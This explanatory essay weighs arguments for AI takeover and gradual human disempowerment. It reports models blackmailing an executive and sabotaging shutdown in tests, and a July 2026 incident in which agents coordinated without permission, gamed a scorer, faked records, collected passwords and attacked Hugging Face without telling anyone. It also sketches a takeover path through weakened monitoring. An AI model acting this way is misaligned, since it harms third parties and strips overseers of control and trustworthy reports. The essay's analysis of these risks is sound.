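The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith set out the best-known version of the argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), which he wrote while working at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. He split the argument into six premises about the years up to 2070 and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier premises were true.

| Premise | Probability | A reason it might be false |
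|---|---|---|
| People can affordably build AI that makes plans, understands how power works and beats the best humans at tasks such as science, hacking or strategy | 65% | Progress may be slower |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | Simpler tools may do most of the work |
| It is much harder to build versions that would not seek power in unintended ways than versions that would, but still look attractive to use | 40% | Training and testing may remove most of the problem |
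| Some of these systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | Smaller failures may prompt a response first |
| The problem grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | A trillion dollars of damage is only about six Hurricane Katrinas |
| This is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys most of humanity's long-term potential | 95% | The AI systems might create a good future |

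The probability that all six are true is

0.65 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05,

or about 5%. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10%, giving a new total but no new breakdown.

Splitting an argument into many steps can lower the final probability, because people hesitate to call any single step almost certain. Carlsmith acknowledges this, and adds that AI could take over even if some of his premises were false. When he used high estimates for every premise, their product rose to about 40%.

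The first premise looks much more likely than it did in 2021, because AI agents can already work for days on a plan and break into well-defended companies. Treating the first two premises as certain and keeping Carlsmith's other figures gives an overall probability of about 10%. The remaining questions are whether AI systems would have the motive, ability and opportunity to take power.

### Why many goals might favour power

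An AI system could seek control because it would help achieve some other goal, even if the system didn't hate people or value power for its own sake. Suppose a shipping company's AI has the single goal of delivering as many parcels as possible over the next 50 years. It would deliver more if it had extra money, computing power and warehouses, and if nobody switched it off or changed its goal. The same things would help an AI whose goal was to prove theorems or plant trees. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence, because agents with very different final goals would find the same means useful. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued for a version of it in 2008, and Nick Bostrom gave it its standard form in 2012.

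Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, accepts that power is useful for many goals but argues that this falls far short of showing that AI systems would take over. He notes that money would help him with many of his goals, yet he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Most people who seek some power have no interest in ruling the world. The takeover argument has to show that AI systems would seek power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity, which is a far stronger claim than that power is useful.

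Some researchers have tried to support the argument with mathematics. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021) that, in a certain class of simple models, keeping options open is the best strategy for most possible goals. In a simplified example, an agent can switch itself off, which leaves it in one state permanently, or stay on and settle in any of 99 other states. If each of the 100 states is equally likely to be the one it values most, there is a 1% chance that it will switch itself off.

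Thorstad objects that real agents don't get their goals at random. He gives the example that he would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her, and that being able to blackmail or murder her as well doesn't make him more likely to harm her. Counting the possible goals that favour bad behaviour reveals little about an agent whose training shaped its goals.

Thorstad also shows how easily the count can change. He replaces the single "off" state with 900 harmless states that the agent can never leave, where it counts sheep in slightly different ways. Of the 999 states that result, the agent's favourite is a sheep-counting one about 90% of the time. He suspects this means that counting states is a poor guide to what an agent will do, rather than that developers have a remarkably easy way to make AI safe.

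Even a proof that AI systems would avoid shutdown wouldn't show that they would try to disempower humanity. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow has argued that disempowering people might reduce an AI's options, for instance by leaving it with fewer others to interact with.

These objections seriously weaken the theorems, but people who worry about takeover don't need the theorems. They need only claim that training sometimes produces the wrong goals, as it certainly does in simple systems. In one experiment, researchers rewarded an agent for having few visibly dry tomatoes, and it learned to put a bucket over its head instead of watering them. Thorstad replies that language models understand what people mean far better than such agents do. He asked GPT-4o whether it would give every living person tumours to cure cancer faster, and it said no and gave the right moral reasons. How reassuring this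 is depends on whether models that can give the right answer also act on it.

### Blackmail and shutdown in the laboratory

In June 2025 Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, which tested 16 leading models from several companies by having each handle email for a fictional firm. In the best-known scenario, the model learned from the emails that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut it down that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. When the researchers removed both the threat to the model and the conflict between its goal and the firm's plans, the models did not blackmail him.

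Anthropic acknowledged that the set-up was contrived. The emails gave the model both the threat and the means of blackmail, and left few other ways to prevent the threat from being carried out. The model had been trained on millions of stories, and may simply have continued this one in the usual way, with blackmail.

One result counts against that explanation. The researchers had Claude Opus 4 consider whether the scenario was real before it acted. It used blackmail in 55% of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those where it wrote that it was in a test. The comparison isn't clean, because the model reached its own view in each run, so the two groups of runs may have differed in other ways. But the result is a good reason to distrust reassuring test results from models that can tell when they are being tested.

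Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, gave models a series of easy maths problems and warned them that the computer would shut down partway through. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. When the instructions told it to allow the shutdown, it still sabotaged it in 7 of 100.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind reran the shutdown test on o3 with a sentence making clear that allowing the shutdown took priority over finishing the maths problems, and the sabotage disappeared. That suggests the model was mostly confused about which instruction mattered more. Palisade then tried more models and wordings, and found that some models still interfered despite explicit instructions not to, in one case in 97% of runs. Confusion therefore doesn't explain every case, but a strong drive to complete tasks would explain the remaining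 ones at least as well as a drive for self-preservation.

Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute made a broader criticism in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025). They compared this kind of research to attempts in the 1970s to teach apes sign language, when scientists based large claims on striking anecdotes and read human intentions into the animals' behaviour. They asked for better controls and more careful language about what models "want".

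The headline figure is also out of date for models from Anthropic, which published it. The company reported in 2026 that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, had blackmailed anyone in its test. Training can evidently remove this behaviour, at least where developers know to look for it. But a famous test is the easiest kind to train for, and a perfect score is weak evidence of how a model will behave in situations nobody thought to test.

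### What 1,200 agents did in July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a test of whether AI can exploit known flaws in software. The agents were supposed to work in isolation. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data.

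The designers of the ExploitGym test estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs can't be exploited in the intended way, so many agents had impossible tasks and began looking for ways to cheat. Within hours of setting up their main message board, they had worked out how to produce the right answers without solving the problems. But they believed that an automated scorer would read the records of their work and fail anyone who had got the answer improperly. They spent days trying to fool this check, which didn't exist, when they could have submitted their answers and received full marks.

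The agents organised themselves surprisingly well. One handed out hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. Others set rules about who could change shared files, and eventually signed important messages cryptographically to prevent impersonation. Some experiments were likely to ruin the task of whichever agent ran them, so the agents recruiting for them looked for others with little budget left and pressed them to volunteer. Several did, and their runs ended early.

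An officer deciding whether to join a coup has to guess what the other officers will do. These agents could read each other's plans on the board, and they did not risk prison or execution. Of the 533 agents active there when the attack began to spread, more than 90% quickly joined. One of them noted that the attack was outside its task, then reasoned: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

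METR looked at the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Ninety-seven aimed to get information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 aimed to get solutions or records of other agents' attempts. Sixty-six aimed more broadly to get passwords or computing resources for the group, and 21 aimed to help their peers. These figures are approximate because an AI system classified the reasoning and the investigators had no time to check its work in detail.

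This incident is much stronger evidence that AI agents will coordinate without permission than that they want to rule people. The agents were trying to pass a test, and METR did not list control over people among their motives. Some gave up their own runs for the group, so those agents were not putting their own survival first. The agent that had handed out many assignments seems to have stopped pursuing Hugging Face once it found nothing there that would help with the scoring.

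Still, the incident fits the idea of instrumental convergence rather well. The agents started with a mundane goal and within three days were collecting other people's passwords because these might be useful. They were also willing to tamper with evidence, and about 7% of the transcripts METR examined contained faked records of what an agent had done. The fakes METR found were small trials, and when the agents reasoned about altering transcripts, they focused on the automated scorer. They rarely seemed interested in deceiving people, but the same fakes could have misled a human investigator.

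The agents' behaviour also weakens Thorstad's argument from GPT-4o's good answers. Many of them recognised that the attack was unauthorised, and some wrote that it might be unethical. One refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to data because it would be manipulative. But these concerns rarely stopped an agent from taking part, and no agent told a human what was happening. Knowing that something is wrong evidently isn't enough to stop agents from doing it, at least when the task is impossible and hundreds of other agents are already doing it.

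The investigation covered only 7 to 13 July, although Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, notes that agents had used unauthorised message boards since May and were still compromising OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. It did not examine whether the agents would have done something worse. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the investigators' report. The investigators also couldn't run the model responsible for most of the activity, which OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes as an internal prototype not intended for release.

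The investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had played a small part in the incident, to review more than a thousand very long transcripts. Commenters on the forum version, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, thought this would be unacceptable if models were scheming together. One pointed to a footnote in which the investigators admit that an AI's summary had played down one agent's plainly deceptive act.

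### Could agents keep control of anything?

A few months before the break-in, METR had assessed whether AI agents inside leading companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concludes that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but that they lacked the means to make it robust against a serious effort to find it and shut it down. METR expected this to change substantially within months.

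July's events support both halves of that judgment. The agents' activity caused an outage at OpenAI on 4 July, and the company investigated, paused some tests and wiped the message board the agents were using. It restarted the tests on 7 July, but by the next day agents had built new boards. However, the agents had done little to prepare for being stopped. Most of them stopped running on 12 July, for reasons METR couldn't establish, and Hugging Face locked out the rest a day later. OpenAI then deactivated the main model and barred even its own researchers from using it.

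More careful agents might be harder to catch. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*).

Ajeya Cotra, one of the July investigators, wrote in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) that compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She expected frontier agents to be capable of a hidden, lasting rogue deployment inside an AI company within another six months, by early 2027.

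She thinks the hidden agents could then recruit newer, more capable models and weaken the company's monitoring. As the company handed more work to AI, the agents could gain control of its operations and the development of its future systems. Governments and armies might by then depend on those systems, which would let the agents seize physical power as well.

This scenario has about five steps, from the first hidden deployment to the final seizure. If each had a 50% chance of following from the one before, the whole sequence would have about a 3% chance, or about 33% if each had an 80% chance. Nobody has good figures for any of the steps. The later ones may also get easier once the first succeeds, because compromised systems would be helping to build and check their successors.

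Cotra's path is more specific than most. Chin (2025) complains in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* that few accounts of AI catastrophe explain step by step how it would happen. Cotra's "more than 50% of the way" was mainly a comparison of the scale of the agents' cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness with earlier incidents. The agents were nowhere near halfway in terms of what they controlled, since they had some of two companies' computers for a few days and no force at all.

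Carlsmith distinguishes seeking power from getting it. A misaligned system would need some mixture of secrecy, money, computing power, hacking ability and human help, and people would be competing with it for most of these. He thinks society may well see a series of worsening failures, contain each one, and respond with new laws, product recalls or international agreements. He worries that AI might improve too quickly for society to respond this way, or that cautious developers might lose out to reckless ones.

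### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject much of this account. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations take a long time to adapt. They also think that people confuse intelligence with power, and that an AI system's power depends on what its owners let it do, however clever it is.

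They find the classic takeover story implausible because an AI system would have to prove itself on lesser tasks before anyone put it in charge of something important. A system that pursued its goals in absurdly literal ways would fail long before anyone let it control a power grid. They don't expect developers to make every model trustworthy, and would instead rely on measures that companies already use for other software and for staff, such as limited permissions, monitoring and automatic cut-offs.

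The Hugging Face attack poses a problem for the first of these arguments. An agent can do good work on ordinary tasks and still behave very badly when it meets an impossible one, so a clean record on lesser jobs may not reveal the problem. What the attack means for the second argument is less clear. Ordinary security failed at one of the world's leading AI companies, which also restarted its tests within days of finding a serious breach. But the weaknesses were familiar. The agents shared software that its makers hadn't designed to keep users apart, and they found working passwords that someone had left exposed on the internet. Better security might have stopped them, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, but it is unclear whether companies racing each other will pay for it.

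A related objection is that software can't use physical force by itself. To rule, AI systems would need people or machines to use force for them, and today's armies have few autonomous machines to take over. AI systems would also need human workers to keep power stations running and make new chips. An AI that got rid of these workers now would soon lose the electricity it runs on.

People who think AI systems could take over have two replies. The first is that the systems could pay, deceive or blackmail people into helping, and many of those people wouldn't know who they were working for. This is plausible for a crime but much less so for governing a hostile population. The second is that the systems could behave well until robots did most of the work. This reply is better, and it makes the scenario depend on the same automation that a human plotter would need.

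Waiting also has a downside for an AI system. In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, Carlsmith observes that classic versions of the argument assume AI could take over very easily, in many different ways. If takeover were harder, an AI system would have to weigh attempting it against continuing to cooperate. Suppose a successful takeover is worth 1 to the system, a failed one 0, and continued cooperation c. It should make the attempt only if its chance of success is greater than c. A system that gets 70% of what it wants by cooperating needs better than a 70% chance. A system that expects its developer to replace it next month, leaving it with only 5% of what it wants, would attempt a takeover with a 6% chance of success.

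AI companies replace their models every few months, so a misaligned model may gain little by waiting. That could be good for everyone else, because desperate attempts by weak systems would probably fail and serve as warnings. It would be less reassuring if models cared about their successors or peers as much as some of the July agents seemed to.

### Which kind of takeover, and would it matter?

Most of what an AI takeover needs, a human-led coup needs too.

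| What each scenario needs | Human-led coup | AI takeover |
|---|---|---|
| AI does the work of soldiers and officials | Yes, or enough of it to reduce the need for human helpers | Yes, unless people can be paid or tricked into doing it |
| AI hides its real aims from inspectors | Only if the plot relies on secret loyalty | Yes, until it is strong enough to act openly |
| A few systems are far ahead of the rest | Helpful | Helpful, unless rival systems cooperate |
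| The state reacts too late | Yes | Yes |
| AI obeys the person giving orders | Yes | No |

The last row matters most for prevention. Making AI more obedient reduces the risk of an AI takeover but also makes AI more useful to a human plotting a coup. Most other defences work against both threats, including audits for hidden aims, stop orders that no single system can undo, and limits on how many weapons share the same software. An audit that uncovers a hidden aim is useful whether an executive planted the aim or it arose by accident in training.

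A human coup could also become an AI takeover. The physicist Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, argues in *Control Inversion* (2025) that superintelligent AI would absorb power rather than grant it to whoever built it. Part of the difficulty is speed, since an AI staff that works 50 times as fast as its ruler gets through more than two weeks of work while the ruler sleeps for eight hours. The ruler would have to approve plans they couldn't follow, relying on summaries written by the systems they were meant to supervise.

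A usurper who had used machines to replace generals and officials would be especially vulnerable if the machines stopped obeying, because there would be nobody left to call on. An elected government that lost control of its AI would at least have an army, a civil service and a public with some reason to help it. Aguirre's argument is much weaker for less capable AI. A few thousand drones that follow simple orders could help a colonel seize a capital, but they couldn't outwit anyone, so the colonel would probably stay in charge of them.

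In *Human takeover might be worse than AI takeover*, Tom Davidson compares life under a human dictator with life under AI systems that have seized power. He thinks today's AI systems live up to human moral standards better than people do, partly because developers reward them for good behaviour far more often than anyone rewards a person. But he points out that the comparison has to be between the people and AI systems that would actually seize power. Suppose 10% of people and 1% of AI systems would take over the world if they could. The average AI system would then be much safer than the average person, but we couldn't infer from the good behaviour of the other 99% how the 1% would rule.

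A human dictator would presumably want some people around, would share at least some ordinary human tastes, and might die or relent, while a misaligned AI might have no use for people at all. AI takeover therefore looks worse for human survival. But human rulers have often been vindictive and enjoyed dominating others, and an AI need not share those motives. It is harder to compare a cruel dictator who lasts for centuries with an indifferent AI that leaves people alone. The comparison affects how much risk of one it would be reasonable to accept to avoid the other, for instance by giving a single leader control of all advanced AI to keep it from reckless people.

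### Grades for the premises

| Premise | Grade | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Developers build capable AI systems that plan | Observed for tasks lasting days, assumed for systems that could outmatch a state | Agents have carried out long, complex projects, including a break-in |
| Many goals favour gaining power | Inferred | Resources help with most goals, but the theorems do not show that trained systems would seek control over humanity |
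| AI systems knowingly act against their developers' wishes | Observed | Agents attacked Hugging Face although many recognised that this was outside their task |
| AI systems coordinate without permission | Observed | About 1,200 agents that were meant to be isolated worked together |
| AI systems want lasting control over people | Assumed | Blackmail tests were contrived, and the July agents mostly wanted to beat a scorer |
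| AI systems hide their aims from people for long periods | Inferred | Agents faked some records, but rarely to deceive people |
| A rogue deployment survives efforts to remove it | Inferred | METR judged small ones plausible in early 2026, but not robust ones |
| AI systems gain enough physical force to rule | Assumed | They would need automated armies and industry, or a great many human helpers |
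| People fail to correct the problem in time | Inferred | OpenAI's first fix failed within days, but the attack on Hugging Face did end |

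## Could people lose control without anyone seizing it?

People could lose control of their societies without a coup or a rebellion by machines if the institutions they depend on stopped needing them. This idea, called gradual disempowerment, is hard to test because there is no single event to look for. AI already does some work that people used to do, but nobody has shown that this has reduced their political power, and much of the argument relies on a disputed comparison with oil states.

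### Why institutions serve people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve people for two reasons. People steer them deliberately by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. These systems also depend on human work, so they have to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and willing to cooperate. The second reason is easy to overlook because it has held in every society so far. If machines did the work, that reason would disappear, and deliberate control would weaken too, because a strike achieves very little when nobody needs the strikers' work.

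Most people get their money from work. Pay has made up about 60% of US GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%, so companies mostly produce what people want. Competition could change this even if no company wanted it to. Suppose an AI system can make 1,000 purchasing decisions an hour, and a person needs three minutes to check each one. A company that checks them all needs 50 people working at any time, and may lose to a rival that checks none.

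Wages might rise before they collapse. While a few tasks still need people, those tasks limit how much the rest of the economy can produce and pay well, so the early stages could feel like a boom. People could also get richer while losing influence. Suppose spending that serves people starts at 95% of the economy and grows 2% a year, while spending on AI's own operations, such as new computing infrastructure, starts at 5% and grows 10% a year. After 50 years, spending that serves people is 2.7 times what it was, but its share of the economy has fallen to 30%. In the worst case Kulveit and colleagues describe, AI systems outbid people for land and energy, and some people can't afford necessities.

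States need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Suppose a government collects $100 billion a year from its citizens' work, and a general strike would cost it a fifth of that. It should be willing to make concessions worth up to $20 billion to avoid the strike. If AI companies pay $90 billion of the $100 billion, citizens' work brings in only $10 billion, and the same strike costs $2 billion. Replacing police and officials with machines would also remove people who might refuse an order. Elections could continue, but politicians might rely on AI to tell them which laws to pass, draft those laws and explain existing ones.

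The argument about culture is less developed. Kulveit and colleagues describe ideas and customs as competing to spread. An ideology that ruined its followers used to die out with them, which limited the damage. AI systems can also write and recommend things, so an idea could in principle spread without much benefit to any human. Their early example is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about them, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then produce similar behaviour in models from other companies. Sydney did little harm, and the example falls far short of showing a culture that has stopped serving people.

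Each domain normally helps to correct the others, but Kulveit and colleagues point out that one domain can also make problems in another worse. The tobacco industry spent money for decades to shape government policy and public attitudes. AI companies could likewise spend their profits opposing rules that would protect human jobs. Even a successful correction may create a new weakness. If the state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people will come to live on state payments just as the state stops needing their taxes.

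### What oil does to governments

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) bases its argument on the resource curse, the tendency of governments funded by oil rather than taxes to neglect their citizens. Drago and Laine expect AI that can replace most workers to give governments and companies the same incentives. An earlier version says such AI is more like coal or oil than the plough or the steam engine, because only very wealthy actors will be able to develop it and a few of them will control it.

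Political scientists disagree about how much oil harms democracy. Michael Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that oil exporters were less democratic, even after allowing for differences such as income. But bad government may itself cause dependence on oil, by keeping a country from developing other industries. In 2011 Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed individual countries over much longer periods, some going back to the nineteenth century. They found that countries did not generally become less democratic as they relied more on oil and minerals.

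Kevin Tsui addressed the problem by studying oil discoveries, whose size depends largely on geology. In a paper also published in 2011, he estimated that finding 100 billion barrels, roughly what Iraq started with, leaves a country's level of democracy almost 20 percentage points below its trend after three decades. In 2014, Ross and Jørgen Andersen offered an explanation for the conflicting results. They found that oil hindered democracy only after governments took over the industry in the 1970s. Until then, foreign companies had kept much of the profit.

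If they are right, the outcome depends on who collects the money. AI profits currently go mostly to private companies, so the comparison with modern oil states would fit better if governments came to depend on taxes from those companies, or owned them.

The link between taxes and political voice also has some experimental support. Jonathan Weigel studied a tax campaign in Kananga, Democratic Republic of Congo, in which the government randomly chose the neighbourhoods its collectors would visit. People in the taxed neighbourhoods were about five percentage points more likely to attend public meetings or submit evaluations of the government. This shows that taxing people can make them demand more from a weak state, but Weigel didn't test whether a rich democracy would stop listening to people it no longer taxed.

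Norway is the best-known counterexample. It had parliamentary government from 1884 and votes for all adults from 1913, long before it found oil in 1969. It put much of the oil money into a public fund, kept taxing its citizens heavily and remained one of the world's most democratic countries. Botswana, which found diamonds a year after independence in 1966, has also held regular elections ever since. So a democracy can survive resource wealth, particularly if it has strong institutions before the money arrives, which is good news for the countries where AI companies are based. But Norwegians still do most of Norway's work and could shut the country down by stopping, so Norway doesn't show what would happen if nobody needed them.

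Pensioners may be a better comparison. Most of them do no paid work and receive more from the state than they pay in, yet politicians in democracies compete hard for their support because they vote. So people without jobs can still have political influence through their votes. That influence might not last, however, if the soldiers, officials and taxpayers who currently make it risky for a government to ignore an election were mostly machines as well.

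### How much work has AI taken?

Studies published in 2026 give limited support to the claim that AI is replacing human work. In *No Widespread Displacement*, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. Drago and Laine had predicted this pattern, since they expected companies to automate the work of their most junior staff first. But Brynjolfsson and his colleagues did not find that AI was displacing workers in general.

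The Banque de France's *Generative AI* (2026) similarly reported that permanent hiring of young people in France has fallen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022, but total headcount has not noticeably fallen. AI may not be the only cause, since Statistics Canada found that youth hiring had also declined in jobs with little exposure to AI.

AI can also take over a task without replacing the people who used to do it. Anthropic said its model Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code in September, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026). Anthropic's engineers still decide what to build, and they check much of the code.

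All this is very far from an economy that doesn't need people. US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026. Even if the share of national income that goes to workers fell from 60% by one percentage point every year, it would still be 40% in 2046. Such a slow decline would give voters plenty of time to respond, though AI that could do almost any job might make the decline much faster. The hiring figures do fit another of Kulveit and colleagues' concerns, that companies and young people will invest less in human skills once they expect AI to replace those skills. Hiring fewer junior staff today will leave fewer people able to check AI's work in ten years.

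### Handing over decisions on purpose

People might also give AI authority because they think it will make better decisions. In November 2026, AI companies argued publicly about this possibility.

The dispute began with a report in Axios. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) cited insiders who said that some Anthropic employees expect people to give superintelligent AI authority over decisions, and think this would often be right if done safely. Mills linked this view to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In February, Amodei said that where lives or safety were at stake, people would want to "turn it over" to AI. In a 2024 essay, he described one possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources to people. Mills also noted that Amodei had said people should stay in charge in many cases even if they decide less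 well than AI, and included Anthropic's reply that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

Amodei answered the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes, and that society should never trade self-determination for efficiency or security. He called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea" and distinguished it from letting AI complete a particular task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug (Constantin (2026), in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*). He said he had mixed views on such tasks, and that AI's role in building its successors might need limits. He also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products" (Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes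 back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). Axios said it stood by its reporting (Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*).

The report and the denial can both be true on the main point, because some employees can hold a view that their chief executive rejects. They conflict over what Amodei himself believes. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, found the denial consistent with Amodei's earlier public statements and thought Axios had framed the matter uncharitably. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks that readers can reasonably infer from Amodei's writing that he supports a handover, and that other Anthropic leaders have been much more explicit. The Straits Times noted that Amodei's post did not address his earlier remarks.

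People at AI companies other than Anthropic also expect to hand control to AI. Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, describes a "silent consensus" in the industry that machines will replace people as the driving force in society. Ball opposes it, and says people share it because they think the outcome is inevitable, not because they think it is good (The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026). An unnamed employee of a large AI company told Teslo much the same thing, and added that rule by AI would at least be better than everyone dying (*Handing over humanity*, 2026). On 30 November, OpenAI's leaders called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people (OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*). Mowshowitz argues that no company has a workable alternative to a handover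 except not building superintelligence.

Amodei's distinction between governing and doing tasks is sensible, but gradual disempowerment could happen even if AI is only given tasks. A minister who asks AI to draft a law has delegated a task. If AI also predicts the law's effects, answers the public's comments on it and decides individual cases under it, the minister may have little left to decide, even though nobody voted to let AI govern.

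### Why wouldn't people stop it?

Voters could tax AI companies and share out the money, which is probably the most practical answer to the economic part of the argument. Alaska has paid residents a yearly dividend from its oil wealth since 1982. In 2016 the governor cut that year's payment by about half to save money, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut. But the dividend survived, and the next governor won office after promising to restore it in full. So people who depend on a payment from the state can defend it, at least while elections still decide who governs.

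AI's owners would still be human and would presumably want their companies to serve human wants, which makes it less likely that the economy would end up serving no human at all. This would protect everyone else much less, since the richest tenth of American households own roughly nine-tenths of the shares held by households. Owners may also lose control. Kulveit and colleagues cite England's landed aristocracy, which started the industrial revolution in a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, an essay later reworked for Drago and Laine's series, identifies humanity's collective position as its main concern, rather than inequality between people.

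AI that was aligned with its users could warn them about what was happening, but a warning wouldn't remove the incentive to replace workers. If a carmaker would save 100 million dollars in wages by replacing its staff and lose 1 million in sales to them, an honest AI adviser will tell it that replacing them is profitable. The damage comes when thousands of companies follow the same good advice. AI would help more if it also represented ordinary people, by negotiating agreements between companies or countries and checking that everyone kept to them. Kulveit and colleagues propose AI delegates of this kind. Their paper gives no strong reason to think that capable, loyal delegates would fail, though a company could probably afford better ones than its former employees could.

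The hardest objection to answer is that the argument doesn't identify anyone who would prevent people from changing course. The philosopher Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes things worse, and show society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. People interpret what is happening to them and organise against it, and Americans have already begun to do so. National legislation has largely stalled, but voters in the November midterms showed they were unhappy about AI, and Democratic leaders, whose party takes control of Congress in January, want to pass a bill (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). Jedlička isn't entirely reassured by the prospect of people reacting, since he thinks the expectation of advanced AI could itself cause serious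 social conflict.

Kulveit and colleagues think people can still intervene, though they argue that a state with enough AI could predict and shut down unrest. But a government that used machines to stop its citizens from taking back control would be seizing power, and the scenario would become a dictatorship. If nobody seizes power, something else must stop people from regaining control. The most plausible cause is competition between countries, because a country that limits AI to protect its people's influence may fall behind one that doesn't. Slow international progress on climate change shows that people can see a problem clearly, have elections and still not solve it, although they can make some progress if they have several decades.

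One reader of *The Intelligence Curse* objected that AI able to run a whole economy could already get rid of us, so lost jobs would be the lesser worry. If AI systems did seek power for themselves, gradual disempowerment might only be the period in which people gave them the means to take it.

### Grades for the premises

| Premise | Grade | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions serve people partly because they need them | Inferred | Taxing people increased their participation in one Congolese city, but politicians also court pensioners |
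| AI replaces human work | Observed for some tasks and probably some junior hiring, assumed for most work | Young workers in exposed jobs have lost ground, but total employment has not collapsed |
| Competition pushes institutions to give AI more decisions | Inferred | Checking AI's work costs time and money, though laws could require it |
| Governments neglect people they do not need | Inferred | Studies of oil states conflict, and Norway and Botswana stayed democratic |
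| Lost influence in one domain weakens people in the others | Inferred | Industries have used their wealth to shape policy and culture |
| People willingly let AI govern | Observed for delegating tasks, assumed for governing | Some people in AI companies expect it, while their leaders publicly oppose it |
| Correction fails although nobody seizes power | Assumed | Competition between countries could delay it, but voters have already begun to react |

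## Do today's rules, refusals and oversight block these scenarios?

AI companies train their models to refuse to help with coups, contracts can limit what governments do with those models, and members of Congress have proposed letting the government block dangerous models. These safeguards would hinder an ordinary member of the public, but they are much weaker against a president or the head of an AI company, who can remove or get around many of them.

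### What the companies tell their models

Anthropic has the most explicit rules on seizures of power. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), which the company uses to train its Claude models, asks Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that illegitimate rulers have always needed, and to refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately, even Anthropic.

People routinely seek power in ordinary politics and business, so Claude has to judge which attempts are legitimate. It should ask whether the person is using a fair process, such as winning an election, whether courts and voters can still hold them to account, and whether they are acting openly. Claude is banned from helping with the most flagrant power grabs, and no argument is supposed to override that ban.

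OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) prohibits using the company's models for mass surveillance or to erode civic participation. But OpenAI doesn't want its models to choose which instructions to obey based on the company's own view of what is good for society, because OpenAI would then be judging morality for everyone. This approach is reasonable for most requests, but it may protect less against a power grab that breaks no specific rule.

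Google relies more on rules for users. Its Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy bans illegal activity and deceptive claims about democratic processes, but does not specifically address coups. In February 2025, Google dropped a promise not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms.

A company can change any of these rules. Lawfare objects to Anthropic's word "constitution" because a real one protects the ruled by limiting the ruler's power, which Anthropic's doesn't set out to do. Mowshowitz, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, thinks it is obviously too early to make the document hard to amend, since it will need many corrections. Both points seem right. Because the document is public, outsiders can at least notice if Anthropic deletes the passage on power grabs. But it covers only Anthropic's general-access models, and the company says some specialised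 models don't fully fit it.

### What happens when testers ask

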